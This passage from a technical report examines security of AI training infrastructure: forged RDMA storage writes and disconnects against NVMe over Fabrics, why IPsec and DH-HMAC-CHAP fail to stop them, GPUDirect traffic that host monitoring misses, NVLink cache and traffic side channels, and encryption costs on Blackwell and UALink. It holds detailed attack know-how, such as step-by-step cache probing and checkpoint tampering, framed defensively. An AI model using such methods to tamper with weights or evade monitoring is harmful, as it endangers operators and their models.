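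In the memory attack, the researchers wrote false data into the client's buffer while the client was reading from the drive. The client accepted the false data, and the data on the drive did not change. SPDK was an easy target because it used a single R_Key for all its shared memory and placed that memory at a known address by default. The Linux kernel was harder to attack because it opens memory to remote access only briefly for each transfer. Each new key was the previous one plus one, but an attacker also had to find the right address and act at the right moment.

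These tests demonstrated alteration and disruption, but not file theft. If an attacker forged a read request, the target would send the data to the kernel's queue pair, where an ordinary user normally can't read it. Theft might still be possible indirectly, though the study did not test this. An attacker who found the block that records a checkpoint's owner and permissions could change it, then open the file normally once the kernel had reloaded that block.

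### Why encrypting the link did not help

The researchers set up IPsec between two ConnectX-6 Dx adapters and repeated the injection from an ordinary account, and it still worked. The attacker's program hands its data to the adapter in the normal way, and the adapter encrypts the resulting packet with the same key it uses for the kernel's traffic. The receiving adapter decrypts the packet and accepts it because its authentication tag is valid.

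The tag proves that the packet came from the right machine, but it doesn't identify the program that sent it. IPsec applies its rules to pairs of network addresses, and two users of one adapter share an address. RoCE's UDP port numbers don't identify the program either. *Exploiting RDMA Mistakes in NVMe-oF Storage Applications* (Taranov, 2022) concludes that RDMA needs its own secure transport that protects each connection.

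IPsec is still worth having, since it stopped most of the attacks from other machines. The forged disconnect request got through because the attacker could send it over a legitimate encrypted path to the connection manager, which did not check who had sent it. Native InfiniBand can't use IPsec, because it is not based on IP.

### What the storage protocol's authentication proves

NVMe over Fabrics has its own authentication method, DH-HMAC-CHAP. When a client connects, the target sends it a fresh challenge, and the client computes a reply from the challenge and a secret. The target can check the reply without the secret crossing the network, and the client can challenge the target in the same way. This keeps out machines that don't know the secret, but it doesn't authenticate the commands that follow, so it can't detect a command that another program has inserted into an approved connection.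 In the analysis by Taranov and colleagues, turning on DH-HMAC-CHAP stopped none of the seven attacks.

*NVMe over Fabrics Security Update* (DeSanti, 2023) makes the same distinction between proving identity and protecting data in transit. The protocol can use TLS to protect data in transit, but only when it runs over TCP. DeSanti says that TLS is unusable over RDMA in practice because adapters do not implement it in their RDMA hardware.

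Over TCP, the authentication exchange produces a temporary key that the client and target use to start TLS. A central service that verifies identities makes secrets easier to manage. If 1,000 clients each used all 100 storage systems, they would need 100,000 separate keys without the service, but only 1,100 secrets with it. Operators have to set TLS to "required", because the "permitted" setting can let a client fall back to an unencrypted connection.

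Using TCP also closes off the local attack, since Linux keeps ordinary users from writing raw packets, but it gives the processor more work.

### The proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to add the sending queue pair's number to every packet in a new four-byte header, which would require a change to the InfiniBand standard. The receiving adapter could then reject packets from a copied connection. A firmware update could instead forbid two local queue pairs from having the same destination, but the adapter would have to search its existing connections each time it opened a new one. An attacker could also learn other users' destinations by seeing which requests the adapter refused.

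Taranov and colleagues also propose protection within the storage protocol. The client and target would add a tag, computed with a secret key, to each command and response, and a second tag for the data. The tags have to be separate because the target must verify a large write command before it fetches the data. The receiver must close the buffer to remote access before it checks the data, or an attacker could change the contents after the check. These tags can't prevent a forged remote write, since the adapter performs it without involving any software, but they would reveal the damage before anyone used the data.

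The other recommendations are narrower:

- SPDK should open the target's memory only to local access and withdraw keys after use.
- The connection manager should accept messages only from other connection managers, and storage software should verify a disconnect request before acting on it.
- Administrators should limit each user's RDMA connections with the RDMA controller, an existing Linux feature.
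- Adapter makers and storage developers should make identifiers harder to predict.

Bedrock's checks, described earlier, can stop the injection where suitable switches are available. A DPU can also remove the shared connection. It presents the remote drive to the server as a local one and runs the RDMA connection on its own processors, where the server's users can't reach it.

### Responses up to 2026

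The researchers notified Mellanox, Broadcom, Intel and the NVMe working group before submitting the paper. They also raised the exhaustion attack with some RDMA suppliers, who pointed to the RDMA controller, which few administrators knew about.

Much of the later work on storage security went into NVMe over TCP. Oracle's *TLS and NVMe-TCP* describes two generations of its Linux kernel, the first with DH-HMAC-CHAP and the second with TLS for TCP traffic. Red Hat's *Configuring NVMe host authentication*, from its Enterprise Linux 10 manual, says authentication is available only over TCP, not RDMA. Sztyber added DH-HMAC-CHAP to SPDK's target, and the accompanying documentation described TLS for TCP connections as experimental.

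The NVMe specifications have also changed several times. The RDMA document of December 2023 has no section on security. NVM Express announced version 1.2 in August 2025, and CBINEWS's *NVMe 规范更新* (2026) reported version 1.3 in August 2026. According to Techstrong IT's *NVM Express Updates NVMe Standards for AI Virtualization and Security*, the main security addition in the 2026 set is support for encryption algorithms that resist quantum computers. Stronger algorithms would not solve the problem of two programs sharing one encrypted link.

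*sNVMe-oF* (2025) presents a secure form of the protocol over RDMA, too. It runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, with a performance loss as low as 2% in synthetic tests and AI training.

An adapter maker could add the missing connection check without waiting for a new standard, so the 2022 results don't show whether a particular adapter is vulnerable today. Operators can test this from two ordinary accounts on one machine, with the firmware and drivers they use. Taranov and colleagues offer their attack tools on request.

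### Checkpoint shards on a remote drive

If a training node saves its checkpoint shards to a remote drive over RDMA, the injection works only if the attacker can run code on that node or on the storage server. That code must use the same adapter as the storage connection, with no virtualisation between them, and the adapter must accept a second queue pair with the same destination. An account on another node is not enough for the injection, although it may let the attacker forge a disconnection.

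A malicious software package inside a training job could meet the first condition. It can already change any checkpoint the job can write, so the injection gives it the most new access when the drive also holds other users' files or older milestones that the job can only read. The attacker also has to find the right blocks, and Linux does not normally reveal the location of files that a user can't open. Each small forged write could change about 2,000 two-byte weights, so a few writes could easily damage a checkpoint. If the shard is a pickle file, a small change might be enough to run malicious code when a job loads it.

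Training jobs need RDMA to exchange gradients, so an operator can't just disable it. The operator can instead give storage a separate adapter that jobs can't open, or move the storage connection to a DPU. Signed hashes would expose an altered shard, provided the loader checks the same copy in memory that it then uses. If it checks the file and then reads it again to load it, an attacker could leave the first read alone and falsify the second.

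## GPUDirect: transfers the host processor does not see

In a server, the GPUs, network adapters and drives are separate devices connected by PCIe, the standard link between components. Data moving between them used to pass through the server's main memory, where the operating system and its security tools could examine it. NVIDIA's GPUDirect bypasses main memory. GPUDirect RDMA copies data directly between GPU memory and a network adapter, and GPUDirect Storage does the same between GPU memory and a drive or remote storage system. Operators use both for speed, but the usual Linux server monitoring tools were built for the older path and miss much of this traffic.

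### GPUDirect RDMA, step by step

On the older path, a GPU sending gradients first copies them into a buffer in main memory, called a bounce buffer. The adapter reads them from there, and the receiving machine repeats the two copies in reverse.

The direct path depends on a PCIe feature that lets a device expose a window of its own memory, called a BAR, for other devices to read and write. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* describes how a transfer works:

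1. The training program gives its communication library the address of the data.
2. The library recognises that the address is in GPU memory and passes it to the adapter's driver in the kernel.
3. The adapter's driver asks NVIDIA's GPU driver to pin the memory and supply its address in the window.
4. The adapter's driver gives that address to the adapter.
5. The adapter reads the data directly from GPU memory, or writes incoming data there.

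Pinning can take milliseconds, so libraries usually leave the memory pinned after a transfer and reuse it. Later transfers need only the last step, which the program can start without entering the kernel. A single registration may therefore serve a job for weeks.

The GPU driver normally lets a process register only the GPU memory it owns. If the process frees the memory or exits, the driver withdraws the adapter's access. An older method, deprecated but still supported, uses two tokens instead. One of them is a random 64-bit number, and the driver does not further check anyone who presents both.

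The size of the window limits how much GPU memory other devices can reach at once. It was as small as 256 megabytes on some older GPUs, but is 16 gigabytes or more on some data-centre models. The earlier advice to register only what a program needs to share applies to GPU memory too.

### GPUDirect Storage, step by step

To load a checkpoint the older way, a program opens the file, reads it into main memory and copies it to the GPU. NVIDIA's cuFile library replaces the last two steps with one (NVIDIA, 2024). The program still opens the file normally, then registers it with the library and requests a read into GPU memory. The file system's driver, which runs on the processor, sets up the transfer, and the drive or network adapter copies the data into the GPU's window. A save works in the opposite direction.

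In GPUDirect Storage, the processor sets up a transfer but takes no part in moving the data, according to NVIDIA. The processor is still more involved than in GPUDirect RDMA, where a program can start a transfer without the kernel. The kernel's role also depends on the file system, because GPUDirect Storage's library can manage RDMA connections itself in user space, according to slides published by SNIA (2025).

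If the server lacks the right driver or the file system doesn't support direct transfers, the library can send the data through main memory instead. The same program can therefore use different paths on different servers, and an administrator has to check which one is in use.

### How much faster the direct paths are

According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage Design Guide* (2025), some processors in servers with A100 GPUs can move only 25 gigabytes per second for each group of devices, while a PCIe switch lets the adapters and GPUs in the group exchange 50. At these rates, the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 weights would take 32 seconds through the processor and 16 seconds through the switch. On the older DGX-2 server, NVIDIA puts the limit from main memory to the GPUs at 50 gigabytes per second. The limit rises to nearly 200 when local drives and network adapters also send data directly to the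 GPUs.

These figures measure link capacity and don't show how much faster a training job runs. The design guide also reports measured transfer rates, such as 13.3 gigabytes per second from four local drives and 26 gibibytes per second from newer storage controllers, but it gives no comparable measurements for the path through main memory.

The gain from GPUDirect RDMA depends on how the server is wired. Performance is best when only PCIe switches lie between the GPU and the adapter, and worse when the data has to cross a processor. A path across two processors may be very slow or unreliable.

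An operator may not need both GPUDirect Storage and GPUDirect RDMA. According to the design guide, faster storage helps little if the transfer can run while the GPUs compute. Systems such as ByteRobust already copy checkpoints to main memory and save them in the background. An operator with such a system could probably leave GPUDirect Storage off with little slowdown and keep checkpoint contents where host tools can examine them. Giving up GPUDirect RDMA would be harder, because GPUs often have to wait for gradients.

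### What host tools record

The table compares the two direct paths with an older path that uses TCP for network traffic and ordinary reads for files.

| Tool | Older path | GPUDirect RDMA | GPUDirect Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call tracing | Network transfers and file reads | Set-up only | The opening of the file, and usually each request |
| Packet capture | Packets in both directions | Normally none of the transfer | Normally none of the transfer if the storage network uses RDMA |
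| Firewall rules | Can block the transfer | Can block a TCP exchange used for set-up, but not the transfer | The same if the storage network uses RDMA |
| File audit | Who opened which file | Nothing, because the transfer involves no file | Who opened which file |
| Scans of main memory | Data in the buffer | No contents | No contents, unless the library falls back to main memory |

Packet capture and firewalls on Linux normally work inside the kernel's network software, which RDMA packets bypass. Some adapters can copy RDMA packets to a capture tool, but an administrator has to turn this on separately. Ordinary RDMA into main memory has the same limitation. GPUDirect changes only the last row of the table, because the transfer's contents no longer pass through main memory.

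GPUDirect affects file auditing less than it affects other monitoring on the host. A program has to open a checkpoint before GPUDirect Storage can read it, so the kernel still checks the file's permissions and can record which user opened it. The operator needs network records to find out where the data went afterwards, because the audit log doesn't include this.

### Set-up leaves a record

Administrators can also log how programs prepare direct transfers. Ftrace, a tracing tool built into Linux, can record calls to GPUDirect Storage functions, and NVIDIA's *Installation and Troubleshooting Guide* covers ways to track which processes register GPU memory. NVIDIA's standard command-line tool shows how much of a GPU's window is in use, which roughly indicates how much memory other devices can reach.

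Such a log can reveal a process that has no reason to share GPU memory. It is less useful for a genuine training job, which registers memory at the start and then uses it for any number of transfers. NVIDIA provides these tools mainly for finding faults and performance problems. Kernel records are better evidence than the cuFile library's log, because the library runs inside the program the administrator is monitoring.

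GPUDirect Storage used to need a special NVIDIA driver, which keeps statistics on the transfers it handles. Since version 12.8 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, it can instead use a Linux feature called P2PDMA, according to documentation quoted in a forum question, *How to enable GPU Direct Storage (GDS) with P2PDMA*. The driver's statistics wouldn't cover transfers made through P2PDMA, so an operator should check which method each server uses before relying on those statistics.

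### The IOMMU and PCIe access controls

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) translates the addresses a device uses and blocks access to memory that the operating system has not assigned to that device. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* lists protection against unauthorised memory access among the IOMMU's functions. If an attacker alters an adapter's firmware, a properly configured IOMMU can stop the adapter from reading main memory outside the regions assigned to it.

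IOMMU protection conflicts with the simplest form of GPUDirect RDMA, which needs every device to use the same physical addresses. In its developer guide, NVIDIA tells administrators to turn the IOMMU off or set it to pass-through, which leaves addresses unchanged. In pass-through mode, a device can usually reach all of main memory. The R_Key check still limits which memory remote machines can access, but the adapter performs that check, so it offers no protection if the adapter is compromised.

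A related setting, PCIe Access Control Services (ACS), can force traffic between two devices to go up to the processor, where the IOMMU can check it. Without this redirection, a PCIe switch can pass data directly from an adapter to a GPU. Skipping the processor makes the transfer faster but also prevents the IOMMU from checking it.

NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* still advises administrators to disable ACS on PCIe switches when the operating system runs directly on the hardware, because ACS can slow GPU communication considerably or even make it hang. Virtual machines need ACS, so for them NVIDIA recommends turning on Address Translation Services (ATS) in the network adapters. With ATS, a device requests an approved address from the IOMMU in advance and can then send data directly. This keeps more of the protection than disabling ACS, but the operator still has to trust the device to use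 only approved addresses.

The advice differs for NVIDIA's newer Grace Blackwell systems. According to NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration*, the Grace processor does not support ATS, so the ConnectX-8 adapter has a separate PCIe function, called Data Direct, for transfers to and from the GPU. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* tells administrators to set the access controls individually. In effect, the adapter's requests and the GPU's replies take the direct route, while requests that start at the GPU go up to the processor. The page also tells administrators to remove an older NVIDIA package that disables ACS completely.

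An operator who copied the older instructions to a new system would therefore lose protection and might also break GPUDirect. The right settings depend on who uses the server. A device that can reach too much memory mostly exposes a team's own data if that team has the whole machine, but it could expose one customer's model to another if several customers share it.

### Where observation can move

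Operators can still monitor direct transfers in the network or on the storage server. The table assumes that the network adapters, or a DPU in the server, encrypt the traffic between machines.

| Place | What it can record | Effect of encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter counters | Number of bytes, packets and errors | Almost none |
| Switch telemetry | Network addresses, volume and timing, and sometimes RDMA fields | Hides the contents and may hide the RDMA fields |
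| Monitor on a DPU | Connections, RDMA operations and sometimes contents | None if the DPU itself encrypts and decrypts |
| Programmable adapter | Packet contents | None if inspection happens before encryption or after decryption |
| Storage server log | Which client asked for which data | None, because the server decrypts the requests |

If the training program encrypts data before handing it to the adapter, the DPU and the programmable adapter cannot read the contents either.

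Adapter counters are easy to collect, but their totals are of little use for detecting theft. A model's weights take up about as much space as the gradients each copy produces at every step, so sending the weights out once would add no more data than one extra step.

Switch telemetry can show which machines exchanged the data. Training traffic is repetitive, so a large transfer to a machine outside the job should stand out. Operators have to keep the list of expected connections up to date, because restarts and evaluation jobs change them. Programmable switches can also log individual read and write requests, as Bedrock did.

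A monitor on a DPU can be out of reach of an intruder on the host, but it covers only traffic that passes through the DPU. In many GPU servers, the DPU handles storage and management traffic while ordinary network adapters carry the gradients.

*An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* tested part of such a design by moving a server's storage software to a BlueField-3 DPU. One channel handled authentication and file operations, and another carried the data. The data went to the DPU's memory, where security software could inspect it. Over RDMA, the storage software performed similarly on the DPU and on the host, but the test used only one client and one storage server on a 100-gigabit network. The paper leaves direct transfers to the GPU for future work. In the version it outlines, the storage server would write straight into GPU memory, so software on the DPU would no longer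 have a copy to inspect.

A programmable adapter can examine data as it passes. Heer and colleagues added a small neural network to RoCE BALBOA, their open-source RDMA design for reconfigurable chips, to detect malware in incoming packets. It detected 97.8% of packets that contained only malware and 89.4% of cases where malware was part of a larger message. The check ran alongside normal packet processing and caused no measurable slowdown. When it flags a packet, the adapter can alert software on the host, which then handles the response.

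The detector would not recognise stolen weights, because it was trained to tell malware from ordinary tables, images and text. False alarms could also be a problem. A 100-gigabit link carries about 3 million 4,096-byte packets a second, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce three alerts a second. BALBOA's traffic recorder may be more useful for investigating theft. It captures traffic in both directions at 100 gigabits per second, with the option of saving only the headers, which makes the records much smaller.

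Storage server logs are probably the best starting point for protecting checkpoints. GPUDirect changes how data enters the client's GPU, but the storage server still supplies that data and can keep its logs out of reach of an intruder on the training node. How much detail the logs contain depends on the protocol. A file server or object store can usually record the checkpoint's name, but an NVMe over Fabrics target can log only block numbers, and direct RDMA reads of the server's memory may leave no record.

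There is much less evidence from large clusters. Operators there already use counters and storage logs to find faults, but that does not show how well these records would reveal a theft. Heer and colleagues tested BALBOA in a research cluster with 100-gigabit links and one or two layers of switches. Bedrock's tests used even slower adapters. Neither test came close to the speed or size of a modern training cluster, where an inspection system would also have to handle thousands of machines sending at once.

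### A flaw in NVIDIA's GPU monitoring

GPUs have their own counters. NVIDIA says its monitoring software, DCGM, collects data on GPU memory and on traffic over the GPU's links. A companion program, DCGM Exporter, publishes GPU measurements over HTTP for other monitoring systems to collect.

In October 2026, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reported a flaw in this exporter that the security company Lava had found. NVIDIA had disclosed it on July 28. The exporter included debugging web pages, some of which kept a request open for as long as the sender asked. An attacker without an account could send many such requests at once until the exporter ran out of memory and crashed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.2 and lists information disclosure as another possible effect.

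Between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers, with over 12,000 GPUs in total, that exposed the exporter to the internet. All of them published their measurements without encryption or a password, including each GPU's model and identification number. About a quarter also exposed the debugging pages. Lava first blamed the operators' settings, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's official, unmodified software.

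According to release notes reproduced in *github NVIDIA/dcgm-exporter 4.5.3-4.8.2*, the debugging pages are now off unless an administrator turns them on. But AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists versions "through 4.8.2" as affected, so operators should check both the version number and that the pages are off. The advisory also covers updates for BlueField and ConnectX products, so moving a monitor to a DPU doesn't remove the need for updates.

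Operators can keep the exporter on a private management network and restrict who can connect to it. They should also set an alert for missing data, because a crashed exporter can't report unusual activity and training may continue normally without it.

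## NVLink and UALink: leakage and encryption between accelerators

GPUs in the same rack mostly exchange data over the scale-up network (NVLink or UALink). Developers often split each layer of a large model across these GPUs, so a tap or a spying program on this network would be close to the weights. Researchers have shown that one user of a shared machine can use delays on NVLink to learn what another is running, although their experiments did not recover weights. Newer hardware can encrypt the links, which protects against a tapped cable but does not hide the timing of the traffic.

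### How GPUs address one another's memory

NVLink lets a program on one GPU read and write another GPU's memory almost as if it were local. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) studies machines in which all the GPUs share one range of addresses and each page (a block of memory) is stored in one GPU's memory. When a program reads a page on another GPU, its own GPU sends a request over NVLink, and the other GPU fetches the data and returns it. Programs can also copy whole buffers or let the driver move pages automatically.

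Older servers connect pairs of GPUs directly, while newer ones connect all their GPUs to each other through switch chips called NVSwitches. The operator runs software called the Fabric Manager outside the customers' virtual machines. This software sets the routes in the switches and can divide the GPUs into partitions for different customers.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs and two switches. The Fabric Manager offered 15 partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four each, four with two each, and eight with one each. Switching a partition on or off took 10 to 20 seconds. When two customers used two GPUs each at the same time, each could see only its own pair. Within a pair, data moved at 510 gigabytes per second.

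### Spy in the GPU-box: timing another GPU's cache

Dutta and colleagues attacked a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs, a model from 2016. The spy was an ordinary user with a program on one GPU, and the victim's program ran on another. Each GPU keeps recently used data in a fast memory called the L2 cache. The researchers discovered that data read over NVLink stays in the cache of the GPU that holds the memory, so a spy can fill part of the victim's cache from a distance. The attack works as follows:

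1. The spy allocates memory on the victim's GPU and finds, by trial and error, groups of addresses that compete for the same small part of the cache.
2. The spy reads one such group, which fills that part of the cache with the spy's data.
3. The victim's program runs for a moment.
4. The spy reads the same addresses again and times each read. A slow read means that the victim's data has pushed the spy's data out.

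The spy repeats this across the cache to map the victim's memory activity over time. Dutta and colleagues used such maps to identify the application running on the other GPU and count the neurons in one hidden layer of a machine-learning model.

They also built a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs communicate by creating and measuring delays. It carried 3.95 megabytes per second with a 1.3% error rate. Spying from another GPU gets around defences that separate programs within a single GPU.

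### NVBleed: measuring traffic on the link

The cache attack reveals memory activity, while *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) measured traffic on NVLink itself, on a DGX-1 and on V100 GPUs rented from Google Cloud. One signal it used was delay, since two programs using the same link slow each other. Even a 4-byte transfer by one program could lengthen the other's copy by more than 10%. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) had already reported attacks that used this kind of congestion.

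The other signal came from performance counters, which NVIDIA provides for tuning software. Some of these counters count every program's traffic on the link, not just the user's own. A 2019 driver update lets administrators restrict access to the counters, but a customer who controls a virtual machine can install an older driver there.

The researchers recorded 50 traces from each of 18 applications (eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks) and trained a classifier to recognise the applications. In another test, the classifier had to identify which of 50 cartoon characters a victim was drawing with Blender, a 3D graphics program. The table gives the best scores on Google's machines. The F1 score counts both missed and mistaken identifications, and 100% is perfect.

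| Test | F1 score from delays alone | F1 score with counters too |
|---|---|---|
| 18 applications, each using two GPUs | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 18 applications, each using eight GPUs | 73.4% | 85.4% |
| 50 characters, spy in the same virtual machine | 86.9% | 91.6% |
| 50 characters, spy in another virtual machine | No usable signal | 88.6% |

Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that the hardware leaked information between virtual machines. The victim's data moved between GPUs 0 and 1, while the spy watched counters on GPU 2, which had an unused link to GPU 1. Those counters rose and fell with the victim's traffic, though they did not capture all of it. The researchers had created both virtual machines on a single server they rented, so they did not show that a Google customer could get a virtual machine on the same server as a chosen victim.

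These remedies only partly work. Limiting the counters to one reading per second still left the spy with an F1 score above 40% for the characters, compared with about 2% for guessing. Blocking the counters stops the attack from another virtual machine, but a spy in the same virtual machine can estimate traffic from delays and still score over 83%. The operator could restrict precise clocks, but other users need them, and a spy can build a substitute clock.

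### What leaked, and whether partitions prevent it

These experiments revealed the size, direction and timing of transfers, or which parts of a cache the victim used, but not the data itself. The largest neural network in NVBleed, an image classifier called VGG16, has about 138 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. For a language model, a spy could probably learn how long each training step takes and, from the size of the transfers, something about the model's width, but a stolen checkpoint would reveal far more.

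A covert channel could carry weights only if the attacker already has a program inside the job that can read them. At 3.95 megabytes per second, the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 405B weights would take 57 hours to send, or 14 hours if compressed to 200 gigabytes. NVBleed's fastest covert channel carried 70.59 kilobits per second and would need nearly three years for the full 810 gigabytes. The receiving program would also have to correct transmission errors and get the data out of the server.

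A partition should stop the cache attack, because the spy needs access to memory on the victim's GPU. NVBleed shows that dividing GPUs among virtual machines does not always hide traffic, but Zhang and colleagues got that result on directly linked GPUs and left NVSwitch for future work. On newer servers, customers in different partitions may still share switch chips, and it is an open question whether one customer's traffic measurably delays another's on those chips.

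Nobody appears to have published tests of NVLink leakage on Blackwell or Rubin, NVIDIA's two latest generations. *PAGE404* (2026) attacks the isolation between users of a GPU through a different mechanism, page migration (the automatic movement of memory pages). Until someone tests the newer links, operators can avoid the problem by giving a whole server or rack to one customer. These attacks pose little risk to a developer that trains a single model on its own cluster, unless it also runs less trusted software on the same machines.

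### NVIDIA's protection, from Hopper to Rubin

NVIDIA uses confidential computing to defend against a tapped link or an untrusted operator. It runs a job in hardware-isolated memory that the machine's owner cannot read. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU also needs a CPU that can isolate a virtual machine, using either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. NVIDIA has extended the protection with each generation.

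| Generation | Largest protected group | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin | 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Encrypted |

Protected PCIe, Hopper's mode for several GPUs, encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs but not between the GPUs. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. Instead, one virtual machine receives all eight GPUs and all four NVLink switches, so no other customer shares the links. This would not stop someone from reading the traffic with a probe on the wires.

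Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for NVLink encryption, but the software came later. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user asked why NVLink did not appear in a protected virtual machine with eight GPUs. NVIDIA replied that support for its B200 GPUs would come in a future release, and the user later confirmed that it worked with driver version 590. An operator needs recent software and the right settings as well as a Blackwell GPU.

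Before a customer sends a model to a GPU, the GPU has to prove that it is genuine and runs approved firmware, a process called attestation. The GPU has a key fused into the chip and accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. At startup, it records measurements of its firmware and configuration. The driver in the protected virtual machine then opens an encrypted session with the GPU and requests a report of those measurements, which the GPU signs. According to NVIDIA, the customer should continue only if the report is valid.

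NVIDIA encrypts data passing between the CPU and GPU using AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. Both ends count the messages and use the count as the nonce, so the receiver rejects altered or repeated messages. The GPU's main memory is not encrypted, according to Yin and Wang, but access controls protect it. Tapping this memory is hard because it sits in the same package as the GPU chip.

Confidential mode also turns off the performance counters, which removes the signal that NVBleed picked up from another virtual machine. NVIDIA disables some of the GPU's timing functions to make delays harder to measure, but a spy could still use another GPU timer or an ordinary clock, as people who benchmark the system do.

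The next step is Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that combines Rubin GPUs with NVIDIA's Vera processors. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts the entire NVLink network and the other connections between the chips. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as a single security domain. Previously, a model that needed more than eight GPUs had to extend beyond one protected group. NVIDIA also offers a "bare-metal" version, in which a developer runs and verifies the machines itself, so it does not have to trust the company that houses them.

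### What encryption costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the performance of one eight-GPU B200 server with confidential computing on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, but they report both poor and good results.

| Measurement | Protection off | Protection on | Change |
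|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce, four GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% slower |
| Small write to another GPU | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | About 4 times as long |
| Training step, 41-billion-parameter model | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% longer |
| The same model with 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% longer |
| Training step, mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% longer |
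| Answering users, four GPUs | 2,458 tokens/s | 2,420 tokens/s | 1.5% slower |

The paper gives the loss for all-reduce as 10%, which doesn't match the speeds it reports. The GPUs calculate as fast as before, and the extra training time comes entirely from encrypted communication. Encryption slows training more than inference because training spends a larger share of each step exchanging data. Asad and Grunseid got the low figure for inference only after adjusting the software. With standard settings on a single GPU, the loss was 34% to 39%.

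NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed, but for inference (running a finished model) rather than training. For Rubin, NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" without giving a measurement. A developer planning a training run on Blackwell should expect to lose at least a tenth of its speed.

The loss could be much greater on a large cluster. In Asad and Grunseid's system, confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so gradients leaving the server must pass through the CPU and an encrypted buffer in main memory. On Yin and Wang's B300, a single process could move only about 12 gigabytes per second out of a GPU this way, compared with 57 without protection. That would fill less than a quarter of a 400-gigabit link. Several processes together reached 40 gigabytes per second, but using them would require more complicated software.

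Checkpoints take the same path but are slowed less. In the Llama 3 run, no GPU saved more than 4 gigabytes at a time, which would take about a third of a second at 12 gigabytes per second. Restarts may be a bigger problem. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model of 59 gibibytes with the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with one they wrote for confidential mode.

A newer standard, TDISP, should remove the detour by letting a protected virtual machine exchange encrypted data directly with a GPU or network adapter. The processor and every device involved must support TDISP, and the software that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

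### The switches that customers cannot check

A customer can verify the GPUs and the protected virtual machine, but Yin and Wang found that on their B300 server, the customer could not verify the Fabric Manager or the routes it had set in the switches. The operator, or an intruder with the operator's access, could therefore change where NVLink traffic goes. Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable if the Fabric Manager can't access the keys, but it can't prevent disruption.

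Hopper's older mode is better in this one respect, because its attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, which is easier when one customer has the whole server. Yin and Wang suggest running the Fabric Manager in its own protected virtual machine and signing the routes, so that customers could check both.

### UALink: encryption first, integrity optional

UALink's designers at first left security to other layers of software. They added link protection during drafting, and version 1.0, released in April 2025, includes it. *Securing UALink* (Neustadter and van der Leest, 2026) describes encryption as mandatory and authentication as optional. Neustadter and van der Leest work for Synopsys, which sells chip designs for UALink.

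Without its authentication tag, AES-GCM still hides the data, but an attacker who flips a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted message. A compromised switch could reverse the sign of every value in a packet of two-byte gradients by flipping every sixteenth bit. The training job would then push the corresponding weights in the wrong direction. Operators who worry about alteration as well as theft should turn authentication on.

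UALink 2.0, announced in 2026, is designed for racks that several customers share. In *Four Ways UALink 2.0 Advances AI Scale Up*, Shukla (2026) explains that a pod controller divides the accelerators into virtual pods, one or more for each customer. Each virtual pod has its own encryption keys, which the system can replace during a long training run. An accelerator therefore can't decrypt another customer's traffic, even if a switch misdelivers it. Integrity and replay protection remain optional. Without them, a replayed packet could decrypt to an old gradient, or to random data if the receiver keeps its own count of messages.

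Like SHARP on InfiniBand, UALink 2.0 lets switches add up gradients. The switch has to decrypt the gradients and encrypt the result, so an attacker who compromised the switch could read or change them. The standard specifies how switches prove their identity and get their keys. Traffic that a switch only forwards stays encrypted. NVIDIA's Blackwell instead blocks the switches' multicast feature in confidential mode, so some operations have to use a slower method.

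A UALink product may not include all of this. In January 2026, Synopsys began offering a security module for version 1.0, as a design that chipmakers can build into their products. AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026) describes Helios, a rack whose 72 GPUs communicate through a form of UALink that runs over standard Ethernet switches. AMD says customers can divide the rack into virtual pods that isolate workloads and contain faults, but its announcement does not mention encryption. Version 2.0 is so new that chips with its full security model probably won't be available soon.

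### The attacks that vendors leave out

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA aims to stop "basic" physical attacks but excludes "sophisticated" ones and denial of service. The basic attacks include those that use interposers, small devices inserted into a PCIe or memory connection to record or change the signals. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) object to such exclusions. Their draft calls for encryption between accelerators and is meant to protect AI models from the most capable governments, which may well be able to get a technician into a data centre.

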